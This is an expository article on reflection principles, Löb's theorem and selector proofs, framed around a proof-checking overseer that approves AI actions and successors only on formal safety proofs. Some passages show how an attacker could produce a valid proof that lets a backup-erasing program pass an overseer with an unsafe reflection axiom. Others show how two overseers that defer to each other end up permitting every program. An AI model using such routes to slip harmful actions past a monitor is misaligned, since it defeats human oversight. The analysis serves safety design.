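# Reflection principles for proof-checking overseers of AI systems

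## What a proof-checking overseer does and what it must assume

In mathematical logic, a reflection principle is an axiom or rule that lets us infer a sentence from the claim that it is provable. People do this without noticing when they learn that a theorem has a proof and then use the theorem. But a formal system becomes contradictory if it adopts the strongest reflection principles about its own proofs, a difficulty that goes back to the incompleteness theorems Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

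Reflection principles bear on AI safety through a proposed safeguard, the proof-checking overseer. This program lets an AI system act, rewrite itself or build a successor only after checking a formal proof that the step is safe. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that apply such a rule to their own modifications. It compares the design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of a paper on self-modifying systems, argues for requiring proof, even though good evidence is much easier to get, so that each self-modification does not add an independent contribution to the total risk of catastrophe. If each change carried an independent 1% chance of disaster,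 a system that changed itself a hundred times would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding disaster.

The question entered AI research as the "AI reflection problem", the main subject of Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit. A post on the talk, *AI reflection problem*, describes the problem as building an AI that can prove things about its own proofs, and modify itself based on them, without losing its ability to improve.

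An overseer might guard a server that holds a company's only backup. Someone who wants to run a program there submits a proposal a, which is the program's full text, and a second text offered as a proof of the sentence Safe(a) in a fixed formal theory T. Safe(a) means that for every number n, a does not erase the backup in its first n steps. The overseer runs a if the second text is a proof of Safe(a) in T, and otherwise does nothing. It doesn't test a, look up who wrote it or estimate how likely it is to misbehave.

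### Proofs as texts, and texts as numbers

A formal theory has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A machine must be able to tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. Peano Arithmetic, the standard theory of the counting numbers, meets this condition although it has infinitely many axioms. Seven of them govern zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. The rest are the induction axioms, one for each formula, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that recognising one is a routine mechanical task. T can be Peano Arithmetic or a stronger theory.

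A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, with a few trivial steps left out. The letter s means "the number after", so s0 is 1 and ss0 is 2.

1. s0 + s0 = s(s0 + 0), from the axiom x + sy = s(x + y)
2. s0 + 0 = s0, from the axiom x + 0 = x
3. s0 + s0 = ss0, from lines 1 and 2

The checker, the part of the overseer that decides whether a text is a proof in T, checks such a list line by line and then compares the last line with the sentence in question. This requires no understanding of numbers or servers. Checking a proof is routine, even if finding it took genius or a great deal of computing.

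So far T is a theory about numbers, and proofs are texts. Gödel connected the two by giving every text a number. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* works through his own scheme. Each symbol has a code, with 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". The string "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and these codes are used as exponents of the first three primes, giving 2¹ · 3⁵ · 5¹ = 2430. Since a number has only one factorisation into primes, anyone can recover the string from 2430. A proof is a sequence of strings, so it is coded the same way, with the numbers of its lines as exponents. The resulting numbers are very large (a text with the single line "0 = 0" has the number 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits), but nobody has to write them out. It is enough that a machine can convert a text to its number and back.

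Facts about proofs have now become facts about arithmetic, and T can express them. Two formulas do most of the work:

- Prf(p, φ) is true exactly when p is the number of a proof in T of the sentence φ.
- Prov(φ) is true exactly when there is some p for which Prf(p, φ) holds.

T can decide every individual case of the first formula, Prf(p, φ). If p is a proof of φ, then T proves Prf(p, φ), and if p is not a proof of φ, then T proves that it isn't, because checking a proof is a finite computation and T can carry out finite computations. If φ has a proof, T can use it to prove Prov(φ), but if φ has none, T may be unable to prove this, because it would have to rule out every possible text as a proof of φ.

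### One example, or every case

Much of what follows for the overseer depends on the difference between Σ1 and Π1 sentences. A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number such that …", and a Π1 sentence has the form "for every number, …". In both, a finite check can decide whether any given number meets the condition. Prov(φ) is Σ1, and a single proof of φ establishes it. Safe(a) is Π1. A single run in which a erases the backup would refute it, but a million clean steps don't establish it, because a could erase the backup at the next step.

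Every true Σ1 sentence is provable in T, because if some number fits, T can verify that it fits and so prove that one exists. A true Π1 sentence may not be provable. For example, suppose a program c goes through all texts in order, checks whether each is a proof in T of a contradiction, and erases the backup if it finds one. If T is free of contradictions, c is harmless. But Safe(c) then amounts to the claim that T is free of contradictions, written Con(T), and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. The overseer will therefore never permit c. This limitation is tolerable because the overseer's purpose is to protect the backup from harmful programs, which it can still do while refusing some harmless ones.

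### A sound checker and a sound theory

A faulty checker is one way a harmful program could get through. Suppose the checker verifies each line of a proof but never compares the last line with Safe(a). Someone could then submit a dangerous program with a valid proof that 0 = 0, and the overseer would run it, even if every theorem of T were true. A checker is sound if it accepts a text as a proof of φ only when the text is a proof of φ in T.

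The other way this can fail is that the theory itself is faulty. A century ago this was a real worry. The logician Gottlob Frege had built a system on axioms that turned out to contradict each other, and some mathematicians feared the same of modern set theory when it was new. In an inconsistent theory every sentence has a proof, including Safe(a) for a program that erases the backup at its first step. Even a flawless checker would not catch the problem, because it would correctly report that the text is a proof in T. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. This depends only on its axioms and rules, so checking proofs more carefully cannot make an unsound theory sound.

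The soundness of the axioms and the correctness of the checker are easy to confuse, partly because of the word "sound". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that logicians use it in one sense for a system of pure logic and in another for a theory, and neither sense is about a program. Engineers also pursue the two goals by different means. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an external review of a paper on reflection. The review lists what makes proof-checking machinery trustworthy: few axioms and a short checker. Using fewer axioms leaves less room for a false one, and shortening the checker leaves less room for a bug, so neither measure replaces the other.

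Full soundness is a lot to assume of a theory, and an overseer can often manage with less. Two weaker properties matter:

- T is consistent if it proves no contradiction.
- T is Σ1-sound if it proves no false Σ1 sentence, that is, if whenever T proves that some checkable thing exists, it does exist. Logicians also use the name 1-consistency.

A sound theory is Σ1-sound, and a Σ1-sound theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including false Σ1 sentences. The converses fail. For example, let PA⁺ be Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". PA⁺ is consistent if Peano Arithmetic is, because a contradiction in PA⁺ would give a proof, inside Peano Arithmetic, of Peano Arithmetic's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But PA⁺ is not Σ1-sound, because its new axiom is a false Σ1 sentence, stating that Peano Arithmetic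 contains a proof of a contradiction when it contains none. This makes PA⁺ a useful test case for an overseer.

### Four requests

The overseer can receive four kinds of request, and each leaves it with less in hand than the one before.

In the simplest request, already described, the overseer receives a program a and a complete proof in T of Safe(a). To rely on that proof, it needs only a sound checker and the consistency of T. Suppose that T proved Safe(a) but a erased the backup at step 5,000. T can prove the result of any 5,000-step computation, so it would also prove that the erasure happens, and would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves no false Π1 sentence, and even an overseer using PA⁺, which has a false axiom, would make no mistakes on requests of this kind. This guarantee depends on Safe(a) being Π1. If Safe(a) also required a to answer every query eventually, it would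 no longer be Π1, and the overseer would need a Σ1-sound theory to be sure that the answers arrive. If Safe(a) required a to eventually stop writing to the disk for good, even Σ1-soundness would not be enough.

A proposer may instead send a proof that a proof of Safe(a) exists, for example because the full proof is far too long to write down but a short argument shows how a machine could in principle produce it. The overseer then has a proof in T of Prov(Safe(a)), which is a Σ1 sentence, and the consistency of T no longer protects the overseer. PA⁺, for instance, proves that a contradiction follows from its own axioms. Since anything follows from a contradiction, PA⁺ also proves Prov(Safe(a)) for every program a, so an overseer that used PA⁺ and accepted such proofs would run any program.

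If T is Σ1-sound, the proof of Safe(a) exists, and the overseer could in principle find it by checking all texts in order. But it can't know in advance how long the search will take, because no computable function of a sentence's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. To act without the search, the overseer needs a reflection principle. Its designers can give it a rule that permits action a once it has a proof of Prov(Safe(a)), or add the axiom Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a) to the theory in which it reasons.

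In the next request, the proposer asks the overseer to accept the answers of a fast procedure F in place of full proofs. F reads a program and, for some programs, returns "safe" within seconds. Sometimes this raises no new difficulty. For example, if F approves only programs that contain no instruction for deleting files, T may be able to prove directly that every program F approves is safe, without reasoning about provability. More ambitious procedures are shortcuts for proof search. The natural guarantee for such a procedure is a theorem of T that whenever F approves a program a, a proof of Safe(a) exists. As with the previous request, the overseer then has Prov(Safe(a)) but still lacks Safe(a), this time for every program that anyone may submit in future. It must establish in advance, for all these programs at once, that if Safe(a) is provable, then a is safe.

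The designers can reason outside T, satisfy themselves that its axioms are true, and install F on their own authority. If they leave the decision to the overseer, which acts only on proofs in T, then T itself must prove that its proofs can be trusted.

The last request is to approve a successor, a new overseer b that will use T on its own. With the fast procedure, the old overseer still sees each program before it runs and can demand a full proof. Once b takes over, the old overseer no longer checks any programs. Safe(b) must therefore also cover the programs b permits. It means that for every n, neither b nor any program b has permitted erases the backup in the first n steps. The obvious argument for Safe(b) is that b permits a program only on a proof in T that the program is safe, and what T proves about safety is true, so b permits only safe programs. The second premise is a reflection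 principle for T. The old overseer needs it as a theorem of T, but T does not prove it in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains the reason for Peano Arithmetic: by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, the theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only where it already proves φ itself.

One commenter under *AI reflection problem* explained the difficulty this way. The old system can confirm that any particular proof from its successor is valid when shown it, but to have a reason for handing over control, it must know that every proof the successor could ever find is valid. Fallenstein and Soares warn that an agent whose principle for reasoning about its successors is too strong becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while an agent whose principle is too weak can't approve even obviously good ones.

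## Löb's theorem: why a theory cannot vouch for all its own proofs

An overseer that has only a proof of Prov(Safe(a)) could conclude Safe(a) if T proved the conditional Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a). But by Löb's theorem, T proves Prov(φ) → φ for a sentence φ only if T also proves φ. The conditional is therefore available only when T already proves Safe(a) and the conditional isn't needed.

The theorem came out of a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had worked with a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is unprovable. Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is provable. Such a sentence could be true and provable or false and unprovable, and it is not obvious which. Löb proved in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) that it is provable, and his argument covers every sentence φ for which T proves Prov(φ) → φ.

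### The derivability conditions and the fixed-point lemma

Löb's proof relies on three facts about Prov, the derivability conditions. They simplify a more complicated set that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays introduced in 1939. For all sentences φ and χ:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ).
- D2: T proves Prov(φ → χ) → (Prov(φ) → Prov(χ)).
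- D3: T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)).

D1 means that if T proves a sentence, then T also proves that the sentence is provable, since the proof can be checked within T. D2 means that T proves that its proofs can be combined. Writing a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ one after the other, then adding χ as the last line, gives a proof of χ. D3 means that, for any sentence, T proves that if the sentence is provable in T, then T also proves that it is provable. Establishing D3 requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside T, which is laborious. It takes about a dozen pages for Peano Arithmetic, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

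D1 applies only to theorems, so it doesn't let us assume φ and conclude Prov(φ). A sound theory can't prove φ → Prov(φ) for every φ, because some true sentences have no proof.

The proof also needs the fixed-point lemma, which gives, for any φ, a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ). In words, ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". ψ refers to itself by describing its own number, because the number written out would be too long to fit inside ψ.

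If we fill the blank in a formula such as "x is even" with the formula's own number, we get a sentence. A machine can compute the sentence's number from the formula's number. Let d be the function that does this. Let β(x) be the formula Prov(d(x)) → φ, where Prov(d(x)) means that T proves the sentence numbered d(x). Let b be the number of β(x), and let ψ be the sentence β(b), which is Prov(d(b)) → φ. Filling the blank in β(x) with b gives ψ, so d(b) is the number of ψ. T can prove this, so it proves that ψ is equivalent to Prov(ψ) → φ.

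### The proof

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares Löb's proof to Curry's paradox, which appears to show that Santa Claus exists. The paradox uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then both the conditional and its first half are true, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

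T can't express truth for its own sentences, so the paradox doesn't arise in T. But T can express provability, and Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". Inside T, we can't normally infer a sentence from the statement that it is provable, but the assumption that T proves Prov(φ) → φ lets us do so for φ, which is all the proof needs. Under this assumption, every line below is a theorem of T.

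1. ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ), by the fixed-point lemma
2. ψ → (Prov(ψ) → φ), from line 1
3. Prov(ψ → (Prov(ψ) → φ)), from line 2 by D1
4. Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ) → φ), from line 3 by D2
5. Prov(ψ) → (Prov(Prov(ψ)) → Prov(φ)), from line 4 by D2
6. Prov(ψ) → Prov(Prov(ψ)), by D3
7. Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ), from lines 5 and 6
8. Prov(φ) → φ, by assumption
9. Prov(ψ) → φ, from lines 7 and 8
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9
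11. Prov(ψ), from line 10 by D1
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ and show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. The assumption is first used at line 8, and it leads to line 9, which is the right-hand side of line 1. So T proves ψ, and because that proof exists, line 9 gives φ. T can also prove this theorem about itself, and the modal logic GL takes the resulting sentence as an axiom.

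The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves "if φ is provable, then φ", or Prov(φ) → φ. T therefore proves this conditional exactly when it already proves φ, which makes the conditional redundant. If T is sound, the conditional is true for every φ, even where T can't prove it.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture related to the prime numbers. If T proved the seemingly modest claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable in T, then T would prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

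Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0", and let Con(T) be the sentence "not Prov(⊥)". Since "not A" is equivalent to "A → ⊥", Con(T) is equivalent to Prov(⊥) → ⊥. If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. So a consistent theory that satisfies the three conditions and the lemma cannot prove its own consistency.

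A proof of Con(T) in T would have been poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that the theorem is a bigger problem for the hope of justifying a strong theory T by means of a weaker one that nobody doubts. T proves everything the weaker theory proves, so if T doesn't prove Con(T), the weaker theory doesn't either.

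### An overseer that adopts the missing axiom

If T can't prove the conditional, the designers of the backup server's overseer might add it as an axiom. For each program a, they would add "if S proves that a is safe, then a is safe", where S is T together with all the new axioms. In symbols, each new axiom is Provₛ(Safe(a)) → Safe(a), where Provₛ(φ) means "φ is provable in S". The fixed-point lemma lets the designers write axioms that refer to S even though the axioms are part of S.

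S contains T, and a machine can still recognise the axioms of S, so the derivability conditions and the lemma hold for S and Provₛ. Let h be a program that erases the backup at its first step. One of the axioms of S is Provₛ(Safe(h)) → Safe(h), so S proves Safe(h) by Löb's theorem. S proves Safe(a) for every other program a in the same way. But S also proves that h is not safe, since this takes only a one-step computation, so S is inconsistent.

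An attacker could write the proof without searching for it, by taking the twelve lines above, substituting Safe(h) for φ, citing the new axiom at line 8 and filling in the routine steps. The checker would correctly accept the result, because it is a proof in S. Adding the axiom for only a few programs wouldn't help much, since S would then prove each of those programs safe without using any information about what they do.

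Suppose instead that the new axioms concern only the old theory. Let T₁ be T plus the axioms Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a), where Prov still means provability in T. The proof of Löb's theorem now fails at line 11. T₁ proves ψ at line 10, but that proof uses a new axiom, so it is not a proof in T, and D1 no longer gives us Prov(ψ).

If T is Σ1-sound, T₁ is consistent. A Σ1-sound theory proves Safe(a) only when a is safe, so all the new axioms are true. They are also Π1 sentences, and if adding true Π1 sentences to T led to a contradiction, T would prove a false Σ1 sentence, which Σ1-soundness rules out. Assuming only that T is consistent would not be enough. For example, PA⁺, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, proves that every program has a safety proof in PA⁺. Adding the corresponding axioms to PA⁺ would let the resulting theory prove Safe(a)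 for every program a, including h.

T₁ is stronger than T. T₁ proves that h is not safe, so by the new axiom for h, it also proves that T has no proof of Safe(h). If T were inconsistent, it would have such a proof, so T₁ proves Con(T). An overseer that uses T₁ can therefore approve the program c, which searches for a contradiction in T and erases the backup if it finds one. The overseer still can't approve the corresponding program that searches for a contradiction in T₁.

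The designers can repeat the step by adding axioms about T₁ to get T₂. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes a similar sequence that starts from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and at each stage adds an axiom that the previous theory is consistent. Even the theory that combines this infinite sequence can't prove its own consistency, so the sequence can start again from there.

### What an escape has to give up

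Löb's proof doesn't assume that T is sound or depend on any weakness in T. A stronger theory satisfies the same conditions, so the theorem holds for set theory as well as Peano Arithmetic. The proof also doesn't use the law of excluded middle ("φ or not φ"), so it still works in a logic without that law.

The proof uses the fixed-point lemma at line 1, D1 at lines 3 and 11, D2 at lines 4 and 5, D3 at line 6, and the ordinary rules for "if … then". A consistent theory that proves Prov(φ) → φ about itself for every φ must therefore lack at least one of these. Some logicians have deliberately built theories that drop one of them. An overseer that keeps them all must use a weaker reflection principle, or one about a theory weaker than its own.

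Replacing provability with another standard of acceptance may not help, because other formulas can also satisfy the three conditions. Suppose the overseer relies on a review procedure, and T has a formula A(φ) for "the procedure accepts φ". If A satisfies the three conditions, then T proves A(φ) → φ only where it already proves φ. The same reasoning shows why T can't express truth for its own sentences. If T had a formula True(φ) and proved True(φ) ↔ φ for every φ, then True would satisfy all three conditions, and by Löb's theorem T would prove every sentence.

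### Limits on proof length

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but a real overseer can read only proofs up to some maximum length. Short(k, φ) means that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters.

In principle, the obstacle disappears for a fixed limit, such as a million characters. Only finitely many texts are that short. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and so proves the conditional Short(1,000,000, φ) → φ. If none of them is, T proves that Short(1,000,000, φ) is false by a finite case check, and the conditional again follows. T therefore proves the conditional for every φ, including Safe(h).

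Checking every text of up to a million characters is infeasible, so the designers would need a shorter proof. For h, the conditional amounts to the claim that Safe(h) has no proof of k characters or fewer. This is nearly the claim that T contains no contradiction of that length, because a contradiction leads to Safe(h) in a few more steps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses how long proofs of such claims must be. A result of the logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák implies that the proof must have at least k^ε characters for some fixed ε greater than 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, whether about k characters are enough is an open question.

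Proving that a search for a proof has failed can take more characters than the search allowed. For example, suppose a program searches a sound theory T for a proof, at most k characters long, that the program will output D. It outputs C if it finds one and D otherwise. The search must fail, because success would make the proved sentence false, so the program outputs D. Any proof of this in T must be longer than k characters, or the search would have found it. An overseer that can read at most k characters may likewise be unable to read the proof that its own short proofs are trustworthy.

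One proof covering every limit would let the designers raise the limit later without starting again, but Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, published in a journal in 2019, shows why a consistent T cannot provide one. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. If T proves, for all k at once, that Short(f(k), p(k)) → p(k), then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. Now let p(k) state that h(k) is safe, where h(k) is a program that reads the number k and then erases the backup. If T proved the general conditional for these programs, it would prove that h(k) is safe for all large k, and it would be inconsistent.

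Critch's proof follows Löb's, with a count of characters at each step. It assumes that T can express computable functions, that it can write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does, and that its proofs may use abbreviations. It also needs a bound for D3. If φ has a proof of k characters, T must be able to prove, in at most E(k) characters, that such a proof exists. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because most of the argument can be proved in T once for all k, and applying it to a particular k mainly adds the digits of k, which number only twenty in binary when k is a million.

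Critch expected E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in practical systems, since checking a proof mostly means comparing strings, but he didn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption by proving that, for a specific theory based on Peano Arithmetic, a polynomial of degree 16 is enough. They checked the proof with Lean, a program for writing and verifying formal proofs. This much weaker bound suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of log k. Raising that to the sixteenth power gives a larger power of log k, which k still eventually exceeds. In their version, p(k) also has a proof of at most k characters, so an overseer with that limit could read it.

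"Eventually" may mean only at very large k, because the theorem shows that a threshold exists without computing it. Even the sixteenth power of log k, with logarithms to base 2, stays larger than k until k is past 10³². The threshold could be far lower if Critch's estimate of E is right, but neither result shows that an overseer with a limit of, say, a billion characters is above it.

Critch's main application shows that the theorem also affects what programs do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's source code, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large. T proves for all k that a short enough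 proof of their cooperation would make them cooperate, and the bounded theorem then implies that they do cooperate when k is large. The result is surprising because each copy's decision seems to depend on the other's, which suggests that both searches would fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and every one of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

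This helps cooperation but makes it risky for overseers to defer to each other. Suppose each of two overseers permits a program when it finds a proof that the other permits it. By the same argument, once the limit is large enough, both permit every program, including h, without examining any of them. This can happen even if T is sound, because T proves only that both overseers will permit h, which is true.

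Limiting proof length gives an overseer a guarantee that Löb's theorem otherwise rules out. For one fixed limit, T can prove that every safety claim with a proof within that limit is true, if someone can find and check an argument of the required length. But an overseer that later raises its limit, or hands over to a successor with a higher one, needs a new argument, because no single proof in T covers every limit.

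## Trusting one checked proof at a time

In the simplest of the four requests, someone submits a program a and a complete text p as a proof of Safe(a). To use p, the overseer doesn't need to know that every provable sentence is true. It needs one conditional about the text in front of it: if p is a proof of Safe(a), then a is safe. In symbols this is Prf(p, Safe(a)) → Safe(a), an instance of explicit reflection. Löb's theorem doesn't block such instances. T proves Prf(p, φ) → φ for every particular text p and every sentence φ, and the argument has only two cases:

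- If p is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and so it proves any conditional that ends in φ.
- If p is not a proof of φ, then T proves that it isn't, by carrying out the check. A conditional with a false first half is true, so T proves this one too.

For example, 2²⁴³⁰ is the number of the one-line text "0 = 0". This text doesn't prove Safe(h), where h is the program that erases the backup at its first step. T proves this, so it also proves "if 2²⁴³⁰ is the number of a proof of Safe(h), then h is safe", even though h is not safe.

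Gödel pointed out explicit reflection in a 1938 lecture. According to *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025), the lecture stayed unpublished until 1995, and by then Artemov and Strassen had found the principle independently while working on a logic that has names for individual proofs.

The proof of explicit reflection doesn't assume that T is consistent, so explicit reflection also holds in an inconsistent theory. An example is S, which the overseer's designers made inconsistent by adding the axioms Provₛ(Safe(a)) → Safe(a). An attacker can write a text p that is a proof of Safe(h) in S. S then proves "if p is a proof of Safe(h) in S, then h is safe", which is false because h is not safe. So proving an instance of explicit reflection in a theory is no evidence that the instance is true. When p is a proof of Safe(a), T's proof of the conditional is p with a line added, and anyone who doubts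 p has the same reason to doubt the longer proof. The overseer can rely on p because its checker is sound and T is consistent, and explicit reflection doesn't replace either assumption.

### From each proof to every proof

The statement "for every p, if p is a proof of φ, then φ" is equivalent to "if some p is a proof of φ, then φ", which is Prov(φ) → φ. T proves this only when it already proves φ, even though it proves the instance for each particular p. The proofs of the instances can't be combined into one because each contains either p itself or a check of p, and a finite proof can't contain checks of infinitely many texts.

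A consistent theory can prove every instance of a general statement and also prove that the statement is false. One example is PA⁺, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. Let C(n) be the sentence "n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic". Peano Arithmetic proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, by checking each number. PA⁺ proves all of these too, but it also proves that some number is the number of such a proof. PA⁺ is still consistent if Peano Arithmetic is. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) proves the general version. A consistent theory T stays consistent when we add the negation of Con(T), the sentence that T is consistent, along with every sentence of the form "n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in T". In a structure that satisfies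 all these sentences, the supposed proof of a contradiction is a non-standard number, which is larger than every ordinary number and doesn't correspond to any text.

The sequence C(0), C(1), C(2), … is the consistency schema of Peano Arithmetic. Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every n, C(n)".

T can still prove a general statement about the proofs of the instances of explicit reflection. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) notes that, by a 1962 result of Solomon Feferman, T proves as a single theorem that for every p and every φ, the sentence Prf(p, φ) → φ has a proof in T. Artemov's approach to consistency also replaces a claim that infinitely many sentences are true with a claim that they all have proofs.

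### Selector proofs

Suppose we want to prove a whole sequence of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2), … in T. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, which the *Journal of Logic and Computation* published in 2025, defines a selector proof of the sequence as a pair:

- a selector, which is a computable function s that turns each number n into a proof of F(n) in T
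- a verifier, which is a proof in T that the selector always works, that is, a proof of "for every x, Prf(s(x), F(x))".

Artemov requires s to be primitive recursive. Roughly, this means a program can compute s using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start, so the computation always ends.

Mathematicians often use selector proofs, which give a recipe for proving each instance of a general claim. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, a textbook takes any two polynomials, calculates the coefficients of the product and proves the resulting equation. In Peano Arithmetic, this gives a separate equation for each pair of polynomials, together with a recipe for proving each equation. Artemov argues that if we reject selector proofs, we must also deny that Peano Arithmetic proves such elementary facts.

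A selector proof of consistency needs a recipe that takes any proof D and proves that D doesn't end in a contradiction. One easy case came from a question M. Vardi asked Artemov in 2021. It concerns the theory built from Peano Arithmetic by adding consistency axioms stage by stage without end. Any proof D in the combined theory is finite, so it uses only axioms from some stage. The next stage adds an axiom stating that this stage is consistent, so D doesn't end in a contradiction. The combined theory can prove that this recipe works for every D, even though it can't prove its own Con sentence.

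Peano Arithmetic has no such axioms to draw on, so Artemov's selector builds a substitute for each D out of partial truth definitions. Although no single formula defines truth for every sentence, for each n there is a formula Tr_n that defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, where complexity is, roughly, the number of times "for every number" and "there is a number" alternate. For each such sentence φ, Peano Arithmetic proves Tr_n(φ) ↔ φ. Given a proof D with number d, the selector does the following:

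1. It joins all the lines of D with "and" to make one sentence D*, and finds an n large enough for Tr_n to cover D*.
2. It writes a proof of D*, which is easy because D already proves each line.
3. It adds a proof of D* → Tr_n(D*), and so obtains Tr_n(D*). In other words, every line of D is true in the sense of Tr_n.
4. It adds a proof that 0 = 1 is not true in the sense of Tr_n.
5. It concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of D, which gives C(d).

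If the text isn't a proof, a direct check is enough. Every step is mechanical, and Peano Arithmetic proves that for every x, the procedure's output s(x) is a proof of C(x). Grobner's version collects the finitely many axioms that D uses and proves them consistent. It also works for ZF, a standard system of set theory.

### When a selector proof gives the universal statement

The theorem that s(x) proves C(x) for every x does not by itself establish Con(PA). For a particular number such as 17, explicit reflection lets us infer C(17) from "s(17) is a proof of C(17)". To infer C(x) for all x at once, Peano Arithmetic would need a general reflection principle, which it lacks.

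Artemov calls a selector proof compact if Peano Arithmetic can prove that all the proofs the selector outputs use axioms from one finite list W. By a lemma of Gadsby's, if the sequence F(0), F(1), F(2), … has a compact selector proof, then Peano Arithmetic proves "for every x, F(x)". The lemma works because Peano Arithmetic proves uniform reflection for any finite list W of its own axioms: for every n, if F(n) is provable from W, then F(n) holds. A single truth definition is enough for this, because any proof from W can be rewritten so that its lines are not much more complex than the axioms in W and the conclusion.

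Conversely, an ordinary proof of "for every x, F(x)" uses finitely many axioms, and adding a line that substitutes n for x turns it into a proof of F(n). Compact selector proofs of such a sequence therefore exist exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves the universal statement. Since Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove Con(PA), no selector proof of its consistency is compact. The selector needs more and more of the induction axioms as the lines of D become more complex. *Non-Compact Proofs* concludes that Gödel's second theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency.

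This lemma can justify the request to accept a fast procedure F in place of full proofs. Let T be Peano Arithmetic, and suppose T proves that whenever F approves a program a, Safe(a) is provable from a fixed finite list W of T's axioms. Then T also proves that every program F approves is safe, so the overseer can install F without any new axiom. W could contain every axiom of up to a million characters, although the argument in T for trusting W grows longer as the axioms in W become more complex.

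### Does Peano Arithmetic prove its own consistency?

Artemov thinks that it does, and that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem is wrong, though he doesn't dispute the theorem itself. He argues that David Hilbert's request for consistency proofs in the 1920s was for proof that each actual derivation is free of contradictions, which is what the schema expresses. Con(PA) is stronger over Peano Arithmetic, because in some structures it also covers non-standard "proofs" that nobody could write down. He adds in a survey, *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, since formal systems can verify the derivations they actually produce.

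Most of the disagreement is about what a consistency proof should achieve. In a mailing-list exchange, *Provability of Consistency* (2019), Artemov accepted all of Anton Freund's mathematical statements but rejected Freund's claim that Hilbert's program was more about the truth of provable Π1 sentences than about consistency. Whatever Hilbert intended, the overseer needs its Π1 theorems to be true, because Safe(a) is one of them.

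Artemov shows that selector proofs add no theorems to Peano Arithmetic. If Peano Arithmetic proves that s(x) is always a proof of F(x), then it proves that s(n) is a proof of F(n) for each particular n, so F(n) is an ordinary theorem by explicit reflection. For the consistency schema, those theorems were already known. The selector proof contributes a uniform method of producing them and a proof that the method works.

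A method that takes much less work passes the same formal test. Given x, it checks whether x is a proof of a contradiction. If x isn't, the method writes out the check as a proof of C(x). If x is, the method copies x and adds a few lines that derive C(x) from the contradiction. Either way, the output is a proof of C(x), and Peano Arithmetic can prove this without any truth definitions. Grobner shows that the method works for every theory of the usual kind with a little arithmetic, whether or not the theory is consistent.

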